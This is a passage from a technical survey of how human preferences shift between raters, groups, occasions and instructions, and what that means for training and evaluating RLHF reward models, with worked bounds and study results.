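The last term is the average gap between the two rules. If the inputs don't change, a model with 30% error under the old rule can have at most 50% error under a new rule that differs on 20% of pairs, which matches the lowest accuracy in the table above. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2021) restates the theorem and treats the difference between the labelling rules as a separate source of error.

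Ben-David and colleagues expected this term to be small, and they focused on measuring the difference in inputs, which they could estimate from unlabelled data. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the email of existing users and then given to a new one. They write that it should help the new user, assuming that people generally agree about what spam is. That assumption is sensible for spam but much less safe for a choice between a brief answer and a thorough one.

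Their more practical bound replaces the gap between rules with the lowest combined error that any single available model achieves across the two settings. When that error is large, no available model does well in both settings. If two groups of raters pick opposite winners on 20% of the same pairs, any model's error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 20%. Calculating this term also requires labels from the new setting.

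A more recent bound for reward models has no term for a change of rule. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* considers a reward model trained on one language model's responses and then used on another's. All scores lie between 0 and 1, and *e* is the reward model's error on a response, meaning its score minus the true score. The bound is

|average *e* on new responses| ≤ *C* × √(average *e*² on training data),

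where *C* = √(average over training data of (new probability / old probability)²).

*C*, the chi-squared coverage coefficient, equals 1 when the inputs have not changed and grows when the language model often writes responses that were rare in the training data. Suppose 10% of the training responses were long and 50% of the new ones are, with nothing else changed. *C* is then about 1.67, so if the typical training error is 0.06, the average error on the new responses is at most 0.10. If the new language model can write something that had no chance of appearing in the training data, the bound no longer applies.

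The proof rewrites the average over new responses as a weighted average over the training data. This works only if *e* means the same thing in both averages, which requires a single true score throughout. The paper's "reward shift" therefore involves no change in anyone's preferences. The paper splits *C* into factors for changed prompts and changed responses, but includes none for changed raters. If a developer kept the same inputs and replaced every rater, *C* would be 1, and the formula would wrongly imply that error could not rise above its training level.

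The bound holds again if we add the average gap between the old and new true scores, taken over the new responses. But we cannot calculate that gap without judgements from the new raters.

### Corrections that keep the old preferences

The reweighting method of Ackermann and colleagues makes the same assumption, which is why its weights don't depend on the labels. Correcting for the new raters in the beach example would also require multiplying the weights of old labels that favour the longer summary by 0.30/0.73, or about 0.41, and those that favour the shorter one by 0.70/0.27, or about 2.6. These factors would make the old data resemble the new raters' choices, but computing them requires already knowing the 30% figure.

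Their experiments could not have exposed this limit, because the same gold model labelled the data and judged the results. On the Reddit task, summaries from a language model with one billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning and 73.6% after three rounds with reweighting. The result was similar when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge.

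Not all of that gain came from reweighting. The researchers also changed the drift penalty to measure drift from the latest version of the language model rather than from the original. With one run of each method, ordinary training achieved 59.6%, the new penalty alone 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. These results are stronger evidence that the full method helps with drifting responses than that the weights themselves do.

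Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, start from another symptom of the same drift. As reinforcement learning proceeds, a reward model gives increasingly similar scores to different responses to the same prompt, so it offers the language model less guidance. Their method uses unlabelled responses from the current language model to spread the scores out again. For *k* responses *s*₁ to *s*_k to a prompt *x*, they measure the spread as

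(2/*k*²) × Σ σ(|*r*(*x*, *s*_i) − *r*(*x*, *s*_j)|),

summing over all pairs of responses. Each training step begins with a trial adjustment of the reward model's parameters that increases this spread. The researchers then calculate the usual Bradley–Terry penalty on the original preference pairs, using the trial parameters, and apply the resulting correction to the parameters as they were before the trial. In effect, the model learns more from those old pairs that also help it to tell the new responses apart.

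The formula uses the absolute difference in scores, so scores of 1.2 for a long summary and 0.2 for a short one give the same spread as 0.2 and 1.2. The new responses therefore provide no information about which summary should score higher, and the reward model learns this only from the old labels. A later version of the paper, *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes the method as preserving the preferences in the original pairs. If users have different preferences, the method could make the reward model favor the wrong response by a larger margin.

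MetaRM did improve the language model's summaries, according to people who compared them with summaries the model wrote before reinforcement learning. The trained model won 54% of comparisons after one round and 77% after four, but 69% after five. Dou and colleagues still needed judgements from people or GPT-4 to decide when to stop.

The standard of judgement may also have changed. OpenAI's labellers chose summaries for how well they conveyed a post, but Dou and colleagues told GPT-4 to assess potential harm when judging summaries. They didn't have the same summaries judged under both sets of instructions, so their results can't show whether the change mattered.

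### Does correctness change?

Some labels hold for everyone. A proof is valid or invalid whoever reads it, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Ben-David and colleagues make a similar point about identifying nouns and verbs, a task that depends on general properties of language and so stays largely the same across kinds of text. If a developer wants a reward model to prefer correct answers and has a reliable answer key, they have chosen a fixed labelling rule, and a test with fixed labels measures what they need.

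Checking correctness covers only part of what reward models do. Two correct proofs can differ in length, detail and tone, and an answer key provides no way to rank them. Users may also weigh correctness against other qualities. Some would prefer a clear explanation with a small error to a flawless one they can't follow, and a test that always labels the flawless answer as better does not measure how common such users are.

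Developers usually train reward models on raters' verdicts, even when only correctness matters. Suppose the original raters identify the correct proof 90% of the time and their replacements 60% of the time. The answer key is the same, but the labelling rule in the data has changed. A test scored with the key would show how often the reward model picks the correct proof, but not that the new labels were less reliable.

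### Finding out which rule a model learned

A better objection is that fixed-label tests can help show which rule a model learned. Two rules may pick nearly the same winners in the training data. For example, "prefer the correct answer" and "prefer the answer that agrees with the user" are hard to tell apart if the user is usually right. A researcher can then build test pairs in which the user is always wrong and label them by correctness. A model that learned the first rule will score close to 100%, and one that learned the second will score close to 0%. Probing tests such as the GENIES collection use this design.

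A test with fixed labels can show which rule the reward model follows without any new raters, but it can't show which rule the new users follow. A score near zero is bad if those users want correct answers and good if they want agreement, and the researcher already assumed which one they want when choosing the labels.

Developers can still use this kind of test to prepare for a change in preferences. If they suspect that new users will want shorter summaries, they can relabel the existing test pairs to always prefer the shorter summary, which takes only a word count. The pairs whose labels change are the disagreement pairs under this imagined rule, so developers can calculate *d* and *a*_D from them. If accuracy stays at 68%, a general taste for brevity would do little harm. If it drops to 45%, developers have a reason to ask some of the new users which summaries they prefer. Real readers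 won't follow such a simple rule exactly, and only their own choices can show how closely they follow it.

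## How much do human preferences differ between people, groups and occasions?

People disagree about chatbot responses often enough that changing the raters can change which response wins. In a survey of five countries, Americans chose a language model's default answer 61% of the time and Indians 35% of the time when choosing from the same four answers, translated where necessary. People also disagree with their own earlier choices. In a small study, participants who judged the same two responses again three days later picked the same winner only 68% of the time. Two groups' labels can therefore differ on many pairs even when the groups have the same preferences.

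### A pool of raters as a mixture

The labelling rule of a pool of raters is an average of the individual raters' rules. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, define a population's preference as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers a given response. For a pair *x*, this is

*p*(*x*) = Σ *w*_r × *p*_r(*x*),

where *p*_r(*x*) is the probability that rater *r* prefers the first response and *w*_r is that rater's share of the labels. The sum runs over all raters, and the shares add up to one.

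In the invented example of the beach date, 73% of the original raters preferred the longer summary. Suppose that pool contained two kinds of rater. Those who like thorough summaries choose the longer one 85% of the time, and those who like short summaries choose the longer one 25% of the time. If the first kind supplies 80% of the labels, the probability that a label favours the longer summary is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 73%. If the first kind supplies only 20%, the probability is 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 37%. Most labels then favour the shorter summary, even though each rater's preferences are the same as before.

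With two groups, the shift equals the change in one group's share multiplied by the gap between the groups. Here both are 60 percentage points, so the shift is 36 points. Replacing most of the raters has little effect if the new ones judge as the old ones did.

The shares are of labels rather than people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 28 of the 115 annotators for HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, did most of the labelling. Losing a few of those 28 could change the pooled rule more than adding dozens of occasional raters.

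A new mix of raters is one of four reasons why new labels may differ from old ones.

| Source | What changes in the formula | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix of raters | The shares *w*_r | Several groups judging the same pairs |
| People change their minds | *p*_r(*x*), over time | The same people judging the same pairs months apart |
| New instructions | *p*_r(*x*), with the wording | The same pairs judged under both sets of instructions |
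| Unstable answers | Possibly nothing | The same people judging the same pairs again soon afterwards |

A rater's answers can vary between occasions without any change in the labelling rule, because the rule gives the probability of each answer. A rater who chooses the longer summary 80% of the time is following the same rule when they choose the shorter one. With few labels, this variation is easy to mistake for a change in the rule.

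### Countries and demographic groups

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 3,000 adults in each of five countries, with samples chosen to represent the national population. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a list of 60, such as a request for productivity tips or for a funny wedding toast, and chose among four short responses to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and the other three took different positions on a dimension of values, such as traditional versus secular.

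Within every country, people's choices ranged widely between traditional and secular values, and between security and self-expression. The spread looked similar across countries, so a rater's nationality would help little in predicting which of these values they prefer. But this comparison excludes every case in which someone chose the default answer, and the countries differed considerably in those cases.

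| Country | Choices of the default answer |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

Random choice would give 25%. Some of the 26-point gap between the United States and India may come from translation rather than from differences between the people. Half of the Indian participants read the text in Hindi, which may have made the default answer less appealing. Comparing Americans with the Indian participants who read English would remove most of this problem.

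How much disagreement a study finds also depends on which responses raters compare. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but a dataset can't record this difference if both responses are secular. When the researchers sampled four answers independently from the same language model, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers representing diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Comparisons of ordinary model output may therefore make raters look more alike than they are.

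The researchers used this kind of prompt to build Community Alignment, one of the datasets in which Verhoeven and colleagues studied memorisation. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses. PRISM has only one annotator per prompt, so it can't show directly whether two people disagree about the same pair. Even ten labels give only a rough estimate of a population's preference. If the population is evenly split, the share measured from ten people is typically off by about 16 percentage points.

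Age may divide raters more than other demographic traits do. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected conversations that 23,404 people in the United States and Britain had with 28 language models. They compared 22 demographic groups and found that preferences differed most by age, with some models ranking much higher in one age group than in another. But participants held their own conversations, and if older people asked about different things, the models may have served them better or worse than younger people. The difference in rankings could then reflect covariate shift as well as preference shift.

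*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses votes from the same project, including 14,266 from one ethnic group and 1,392 from another. An unweighted average therefore gives the larger group about ten times as much weight. The paper also examines LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and measures how often two randomly drawn groups favour opposite models. It finds substantial differences, but two groups can favour opposite models overall and still agree about most individual responses.

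### Trained and general readers

The contrast is sharper in creative writing, where readers with and without literary training can have opposite preferences. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with a Master of Fine Arts and 516 college-educated general readers chose between excerpts by human writers and by AI. When the AI had received only instructions and examples in its prompt, the trained readers favoured the human texts for writing quality (odds ratio 0.13, where values above 1 favour the AI), while the general readers favoured the AI texts (1.82).

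The general readers also disagreed among themselves. The study measures agreement with κ, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. On writing quality, κ was 0.41 for trained readers and 0.08 for general readers. General readers slightly preferred AI text on average, but their individual tastes varied widely, so a different sample of them could easily pick different winners on individual pairs.

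*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) similarly compares experts with lay judges. The table shows how often each group preferred the AI text, which came either from a model given examples in its prompt or from one fine-tuned on books.

| AI text | Question | Experts | Lay judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in prompt | Closer to the author's style? | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Fine-tuned | Closer to the author's style? | 81.1% | 80.0% |
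| Fine-tuned | Better written? | 62.2% | 68.9% |

The 19-point gap between experts and lay readers on style almost vanished once the AI wrote better imitations. A developer who measured the gap on the weaker text would have greatly overestimated it for the stronger text. How much two groups differ therefore depends on the responses they compare.

The groups may differ partly because they pay attention to different things. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), which analyses several existing sets of judgements, found that lay readers tended to prefer readable text and rich sentence structure, while experts tended to prefer developed themes and varied style. The datasets also differed in their prompts and AI models, so they can't isolate the effect of expertise. A difference in taste also doesn't show that lay readers failed to notice something, which is a separate problem that arises when raters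 can't judge the responses.

### Changes over time and changes in the question

The best evidence that preferences change with experience comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a four-week randomised trial with 2,028 British adults. The researchers adjusted the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B to produce versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager to build a relationship. Each participant talked to one version every weekday for five to ten minutes and then rated it from 0 to 100.

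After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose at about the same rate, just under 0.2 points per session. Helpfulness ratings showed no overall difference between the two, and this remained stable through the month.

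Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term judgements typically used to train AI overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. This seems right for how engaging people find it, but the trial does not directly measure whether the labelling rule changed, because participants never compared two responses side by side and the twentieth conversation differed in content from the first. Showing the same participants the same pair of responses at the start and end of the month would have shown whether their choices changed.

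Using AI can also change what people seek from it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for this purpose. Their choice of confidant changed, but they might still judge any two responses the same way as before.

There is less evidence about the effect of new instructions. The study of trained and general readers comes close to testing it, because it asked about both style and quality. For AI text written from examples in a prompt, the general readers' odds ratio was 1.82 on writing quality but only 1.06, not a significant preference, on closeness to the author's style. A developer who changed the question from "which is better written?" to "which is closer to the original author?" would therefore get different labels from the same kind of reader. Most revisions to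 labelling instructions are subtler than this, but *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites earlier research in which simple changes to wording or display shifted annotators' choices.

Raters may also understand the same instructions differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could apply their reading consistently, so repeating the same question wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding, but asking raters how they interpret the word might.

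### How often people agree with themselves

To tell whether two groups really differ, a researcher needs to know how often one person would make the same choice twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measures this for personalised responses. Participants compared two answers to one of their past ChatGPT queries, and only one answer was written with access to facts about them. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

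| Original judgement | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

This is a very small sample. Treating all 75 comparisons as independent gives a 95% range of roughly 57% to 79%, but they came from only ten people, so the real uncertainty is greater. The difference between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. The scale also included "about the same", so someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" was counted as disagreeing with themselves even though they had not reversed their choice.

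A simple model shows what 68% would mean in a two-way choice. If a rater picks their usual favourite with probability *q* on each occasion, independently, they agree with themselves with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)².

If a rater chooses their favourite in a pair with probability *q* = 0.8, the probability that they make the same choice on two independent occasions is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. They would therefore contradict themselves on nearly a third of repeated pairs, despite having a clear favourite in each.

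Suppose two groups contain only such raters, all with the same favourites, and one person from each group labels each pair. Their labels will differ on 32% of the pairs even though both groups follow the same labelling rule. A developer who counted all of these as disagreement pairs would estimate *d*, the share of disagreement pairs, at 32% when it is zero. A difference between groups is evidence of a preference shift only if it is larger than the difference between repeated judgements by the same people.

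That baseline has to come from the same kind of pairs. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, researchers agreed with each other on 73% of pairs of Reddit summaries, more often than these ten participants agreed with themselves. People probably find some comparisons much easier than others.

The type of question matters too. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. No repeated rating moved by more than one point. This suggests that annotators can be steady over time, but they were judging similarity rather than preference. In the study of personalised responses, a one-point move from "slightly better" to "about the same" would also have counted as a disagreement.

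Wu tested stability in another way, by asking fifty participants to choose between pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and then explain their choices. In four cases per participant, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants did not object in 91% of these 200 cases. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate".

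This shows that raters' explanations are a poor check on their choices. It is weaker evidence that the choices are unstable, because Wu didn't ask anyone to choose again. The page showed only one response, and some participants reported nothing wrong but still wrote explanations that fitted their original choice. They may have remembered what they preferred but trusted the page.

The same participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs. We can't tell from this figure how much of the disagreement came from differences in preference between the new and old raters, and how much came from both groups guessing on close calls.

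Random instability weakens a preference without reversing it. If a fraction *ε* of labels flips at random, a response that should win with probability *p* will instead win with probability

*p*(1 − 2*ε*) + *ε*.

If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a 90% preference for one response becomes 74%, and that response remains the favourite as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped. This helps to explain why Wu found that flipping 10% of training labels at random lowered reward models' pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The gap between the scores of winning and losing responses was more sensitive, and halved when between a sixth and a third of labels were flipped, depending on the model.

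### When working conditions push raters the same way

Errors in the same direction do not cancel out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful or distressing work could push many raters' judgements the same way. For example, they suggest that raters under strain might come to favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation.

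In their model, *p*₀ is the probability that raters prefer a response under ordinary conditions. Strain raises it by δ(*x*), which may be large for prompts about grief and close to zero for prompts about spreadsheets. If raters produce a share *f* of the labels under strain, the average is

(1 − *f*) × *p*₀ + *f* × (*p*₀ + δ(*x*)) = *p*₀ + *f* × δ(*x*).

The mixture formula applies to states of mind as it does to people. If strain affects 20% of labels and raises the preference by 15 percentage points in those labels, the average rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Hiring ten times as many raters under the same conditions would measure the 53% more precisely but would not bring it back to 50%.

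Shared conditions can also make raters' judgements more alike, so each additional rater adds less information. For groups of *n* raters whose answers have correlation ρ within each group, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the average less certain but doesn't change the expected shift, *f* × δ(*x*).

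A reward model that fits the change from 50% to 53% exactly will widen the reward gap between the two responses by about 0.12 points. Reinforcement learning can magnify this change. In the ideal case, a change of Δ*r* in the reward gap multiplies the odds that the language model writes one response rather than the other by e^(Δ*r*/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If λ is 0.1, an increase of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured response by about 3.3.

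All the values of *f*, δ(*x*) and ρ in this calculation are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that nobody has measured them in preference labelling for RLHF. Evidence that labelling work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent or abusive material. It is unknown whether strain changes which response people prefer, or by how much.

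Companies can test this hypothesis if they record what each rater has previously seen and how long they have been working. If it is correct, raters should prefer validating responses more strongly as they see more distressing material. Stable labels over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions, would count against it. Outside researchers usually can't run this test because public datasets seldom include these records.

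### Do annotations record preferences at all?

RLHF usually treats a label as a noisy report of a preference the rater already holds. Ghafouri and colleagues break this into three assumptions: people have preferences about the responses, the labelling task captures those preferences, and combining many labels recovers the true signal when people disagree. Researchers who want AI to serve people with different values have mostly challenged the third assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels express no prior preference.

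Their argument draws on decades of survey research. Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart, which suggested they had no settled opinion and answered because someone had asked. Later psychologists found that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever comes to mind. Someone comparing two chatbot replies on an unfamiliar moral question may well do the same.

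Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, whose annotators scored AI responses from 0 to 100. They found 683 cases in which one person had scored two very similar exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The researchers then classified 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical but the scores still differed by 15 points or more. They judged that 57% reflected no real preference and 32% a preference constructed on the spot. The researchers had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% doesn't describe PRISM's labels as a whole. Scores can also change without affecting which response a rater prefers, as when a rater feels generous one day and gives every response 20 extra points.

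In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful prompts are. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of the repeated ratings differed by more than 15 points. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

Less consistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful, and removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results in one direction. But part of the pattern may be an artifact of the measure, since two scores from someone who rates almost everything near 100 can't differ much. Removing annotators also changes the mix of raters, and if those removed were sincerely more permissive, their preferences were discarded along with the noise.

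The standard view still has much in its favour. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do have stable preferences in the many comparisons where one response is clearly better, and that someone who chooses a response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a reward model can reasonably learn. Defenders of current practice can add that richer statistical models could allow for unreliable raters and difficult items. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that such models may still treat an answer that reflects no preference as a noisy measurement of one, when discarding the answer would be better.

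Their case is strongest for unfamiliar or value-laden questions and weakest for choices between a plainly good answer and a plainly bad one. The labelling rule still has meaning if they are right, since even raters who toss a coin follow a rule, choosing each answer with a probability of 50%. But their case affects how developers should interpret a change in that rule. If redesigning a labelling page raises the share of raters choosing one answer from 50% to 60%, a reward model trained on the old labels will predict the new ones less well. Yet the raters may want what they wanted before, or may never have had a view. Retraining on the new labels would then fit the reward model to the page's design rather than to users' preferences.

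## Can a reward model be told whose preferences apply?

A developer can add a rater's wishes or identity to a reward model's input, which turns some preference shift into covariate shift. This works best when the input states what the rater wants. On a test of such requests, the best reward model picked the intended response in 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the rater's demographic group to the input of older reward models had little effect, and models fitted to individual users were often worse at predicting those users' choices than one model trained on everyone's labels.

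### Writing the rater into the input

Whether a change counts as covariate shift or preference shift depends on what the input includes. Let *c* stand for the context of a judgement, meaning anything about the rater, their wishes or their instructions that affects the choice. The earlier average over a pool of raters then becomes an average over contexts,

*p*(*x*) = Σ P(*c* | *x*) × *p*(*x*, *c*),

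where *p*(*x*, *c*) is the probability that raters in context *c* prefer the first response in the pair *x*. A reward model that receives only *x* has to learn *p*(*x*), which can change whenever the mix of contexts changes. A model that also receives *c* can learn *p*(*x*, *c*), which may stay the same.

In the beach-date example, support for the longer summary fell from 73% to 37% when raters who like short summaries supplied more of the labels. If every prompt had stated the rater's taste, the probability of preferring the longer summary would have stayed at 85% for raters who like thorough summaries and 25% for those who like short ones, and only the frequency of each kind of prompt would have changed. The reward model could then have scored the longer summary 1.7 points higher than the shorter one for the first group and 1.1 points lower for the second. Without that context, it must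 use the same score gap for both groups.

Including the date in the input turns any preference shift into a covariate shift, but the developer still needs labels from the new raters. A pair judged in 2026 and the same pair judged in 2027 become two different inputs, each with its own fixed rule, so one could claim that preference shift doesn't really exist. However, a reward model trained in 2026 has no labels dated 2027 to learn from or reweight.

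Adding context also fails if nobody knows which facts matter. Two raters may understand "helpful" differently without anyone noticing. Or the developer may know that a fact matters, such as how long each rater had been working, but have no record of it. A recorded fact may be too coarse. If the input gives only a rater's age group, *p*(*x*, *c*) is an average over the people in that group, and it can change when different people from the same group do the labelling.

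A reward model may ignore context even when its input includes the right context. Suppose people prefer one of two responses in one context and the other response in a second context. A model that gives each response the same score in both contexts will choose correctly in only one of them, so its accuracy over such reversals is exactly 50%, however well it judges general quality. Researchers can therefore use reversals to test whether a reward model responds to context at all.

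### Requests that change which response is best

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) presents a test of this kind with 1,097 instances covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each task, language models wrote four responses in clearly different styles, varying in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another language model then compared the four and wrote a prompt for each, designed to make that response the best choice. In one instance, the prompt for a terse, formal response asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while the prompt for a casual, wordy one asks for an explanation of the term at a safety workshop for teenagers.

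Each response wins under its own prompt and loses under the other three. A model that ignored the prompts would therefore get exactly 50% of pairs right and pick the best of four responses 25% of the time, the same as random guessing. So a general bias toward long or formal responses doesn't improve a model's score.

Zhou and Li also wrote two paraphrases of every prompt and checked whether a model ranked the four responses in the same order under all three wordings. The table compares two of the 24 reward models they tested with a hypothetical model that ignores the prompt.

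| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Same ranking for all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| Ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |

Skywork had the best pairwise accuracy of all 24 models, while Qwen3-235B, a general language model about thirty times as large, was the best at choosing from four options. Size alone therefore doesn't solve the problem. Qwen3-235B's rankings also usually changed when the request was reworded without changing its meaning.

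If Skywork's errors were independent, it would get all three comparisons right only about 0.7³ = 34% of the time. The actual figure was 49%, which suggests that its errors cluster and that it follows some requests well and others hardly at all. It did worst on reasoning tasks, with 65.85% pairwise accuracy. Zhou and Li suggest that this is because a mathematical derivation leaves less room for differences in style.

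Real users may be harder to satisfy than these results suggest. The model that wrote the prompts was given all four responses, so its prompts could specify exactly what set one apart, while many users give no hint of the style they want. However, some of the measured errors may come from prompts that don't clearly favour the intended response, since people checked only a fifth of the data.

The test also uses stated wishes rather than the preferences of a population. A reward model that picks the casual explanation when the prompt requests one has followed the request, but this doesn't show that teenagers at a workshop would prefer that explanation. Someone still has to find out what the teenagers like before writing it into the prompt.

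### Telling the model who is judging

Developers more often know who their users are than what they want. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested whether that is enough, using seven open reward models and OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions with answers from 60 demographic groups. Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a question, then converted the scores into a distribution:

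P(answer | question) = e^(*r*(answer)) / Σ e^(*r*(option)),

where the sum runs over all the options. The closer this distribution is to a group's actual answers, the better the model's alignment with that group. For questions whose answers form a scale, the measure counts how far answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If half of the answers on a four-point scale had to move by one point, alignment would be 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match.

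The overall level of alignment depended mostly on the reward model, but the ranking of groups by alignment tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education relatively well, and some religious groups and people with more extreme political views relatively poorly.

These results don't show that Southerners would like the models' choices of chatbot responses, because people may not want a chatbot to share their opinions. The method may also favour the most divided group, because a reward model that gives similar scores to every option produces a nearly even distribution, which will look closest to that group's answers.

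Elle then added demographic information to the prompt in three ways: a short autobiographical description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question about the trait with its answer filled in. All three had small but statistically significant effects (effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15). They did not reliably bring the models closer to the named group, and most models matched the groups better without them.

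Most of this data dates from the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may respond more. But there is reason to expect demographic labels to work less well than stated wishes, such as a request for a short summary, which specify how to choose. A rater's nationality or age is only a clue to their preferences, and people within a country differ widely in theirs.

A person's own history is a better clue, but reward models can also fail to use it well. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions from different users, along with criteria for what each user wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one response that met the criteria and another that avoided them. Reward models given no information about the user chose the one that met the criteria up to 76% of the time, depending on the subject.

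Accuracy was well above 50% even without information about the user, which suggests that the intended responses were also better in general. Human ratings support this. On a five-point scale, the intended responses scored 4.89 to 4.97 for helpfulness, and the others scored 4.30 to 4.55. The difference on the personal criteria was much larger, about 4.9 against 1.5, but the test doesn't completely isolate personal taste.

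Ma and colleagues added the user's past questions to the reward models' input, which made the models less accurate. They then trained another model to infer the user's criteria from the same history and supplied those criteria instead. Accuracy recovered and was often higher than with no information about the user, so the history contained useful information that the reward models couldn't extract by themselves.

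Reward models could do much better if given the right criteria. When a language model was given the true criteria, its scores matched human ratings on 97.5% of response pairs. Finding out what a particular user wants is harder than applying known criteria.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that a reward model's scores depend on the language model it was built from as well as on its raters' preferences. So when a prompt doesn't indicate whose preferences apply, the scores may not match the raters' average preferences.

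One study covered ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. For prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the researchers scored every token in a model's vocabulary as a possible answer. They then compared the ranks of words from two lists that psychologists had compiled. One list concerns individual achievement, or agency, and includes "success" and "skills", while the other concerns relationships, or communion, and includes "love" and "friends".

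Compared with Gemma-based models, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers, averaging 3.7 and 2.3, respectively. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 and 0.

Different training data could have produced this pattern, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stayed roughly constant for the remaining two-thirds of the run. The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words, so the difference existed before any rater's label could affect it.

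More labels reduced the difference between reward models based on Llama and Gemma, and roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed it. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after about that many.

Both models in each comparison learned from the same labels, so differences between raters can't explain their disagreement. A developer who switches to new raters and a new base model at the same time could easily mistake a leaning inherited from the base model for a preference shift. It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary responses, because one-word answers to very open questions are unlike most preference pairs, and two reward models may agree much more often where their training labels are more informative.

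### Predicting how raters will split

A model can predict what share of raters will prefer each response instead of naming a single winner. The Bradley–Terry formula already gives such a probability, but it computes every prediction from one set of scores. If raters disagree, majorities might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

Li and colleagues trained language models to state the probability directly. After each label, the model receives a reward of 1 − (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is its stated probability that the second response is better and *y* is 1 if the rater chose that response and 0 otherwise. If the true share is *p*, the average penalty is

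*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²,

which is smallest when *q* = *p*. For a pair on which 73% of raters prefer the second response, predicting 73% costs about 0.20 on average, and predicting 100% costs 0.27. The model therefore does best by reporting the split, even though each label names only one winner.

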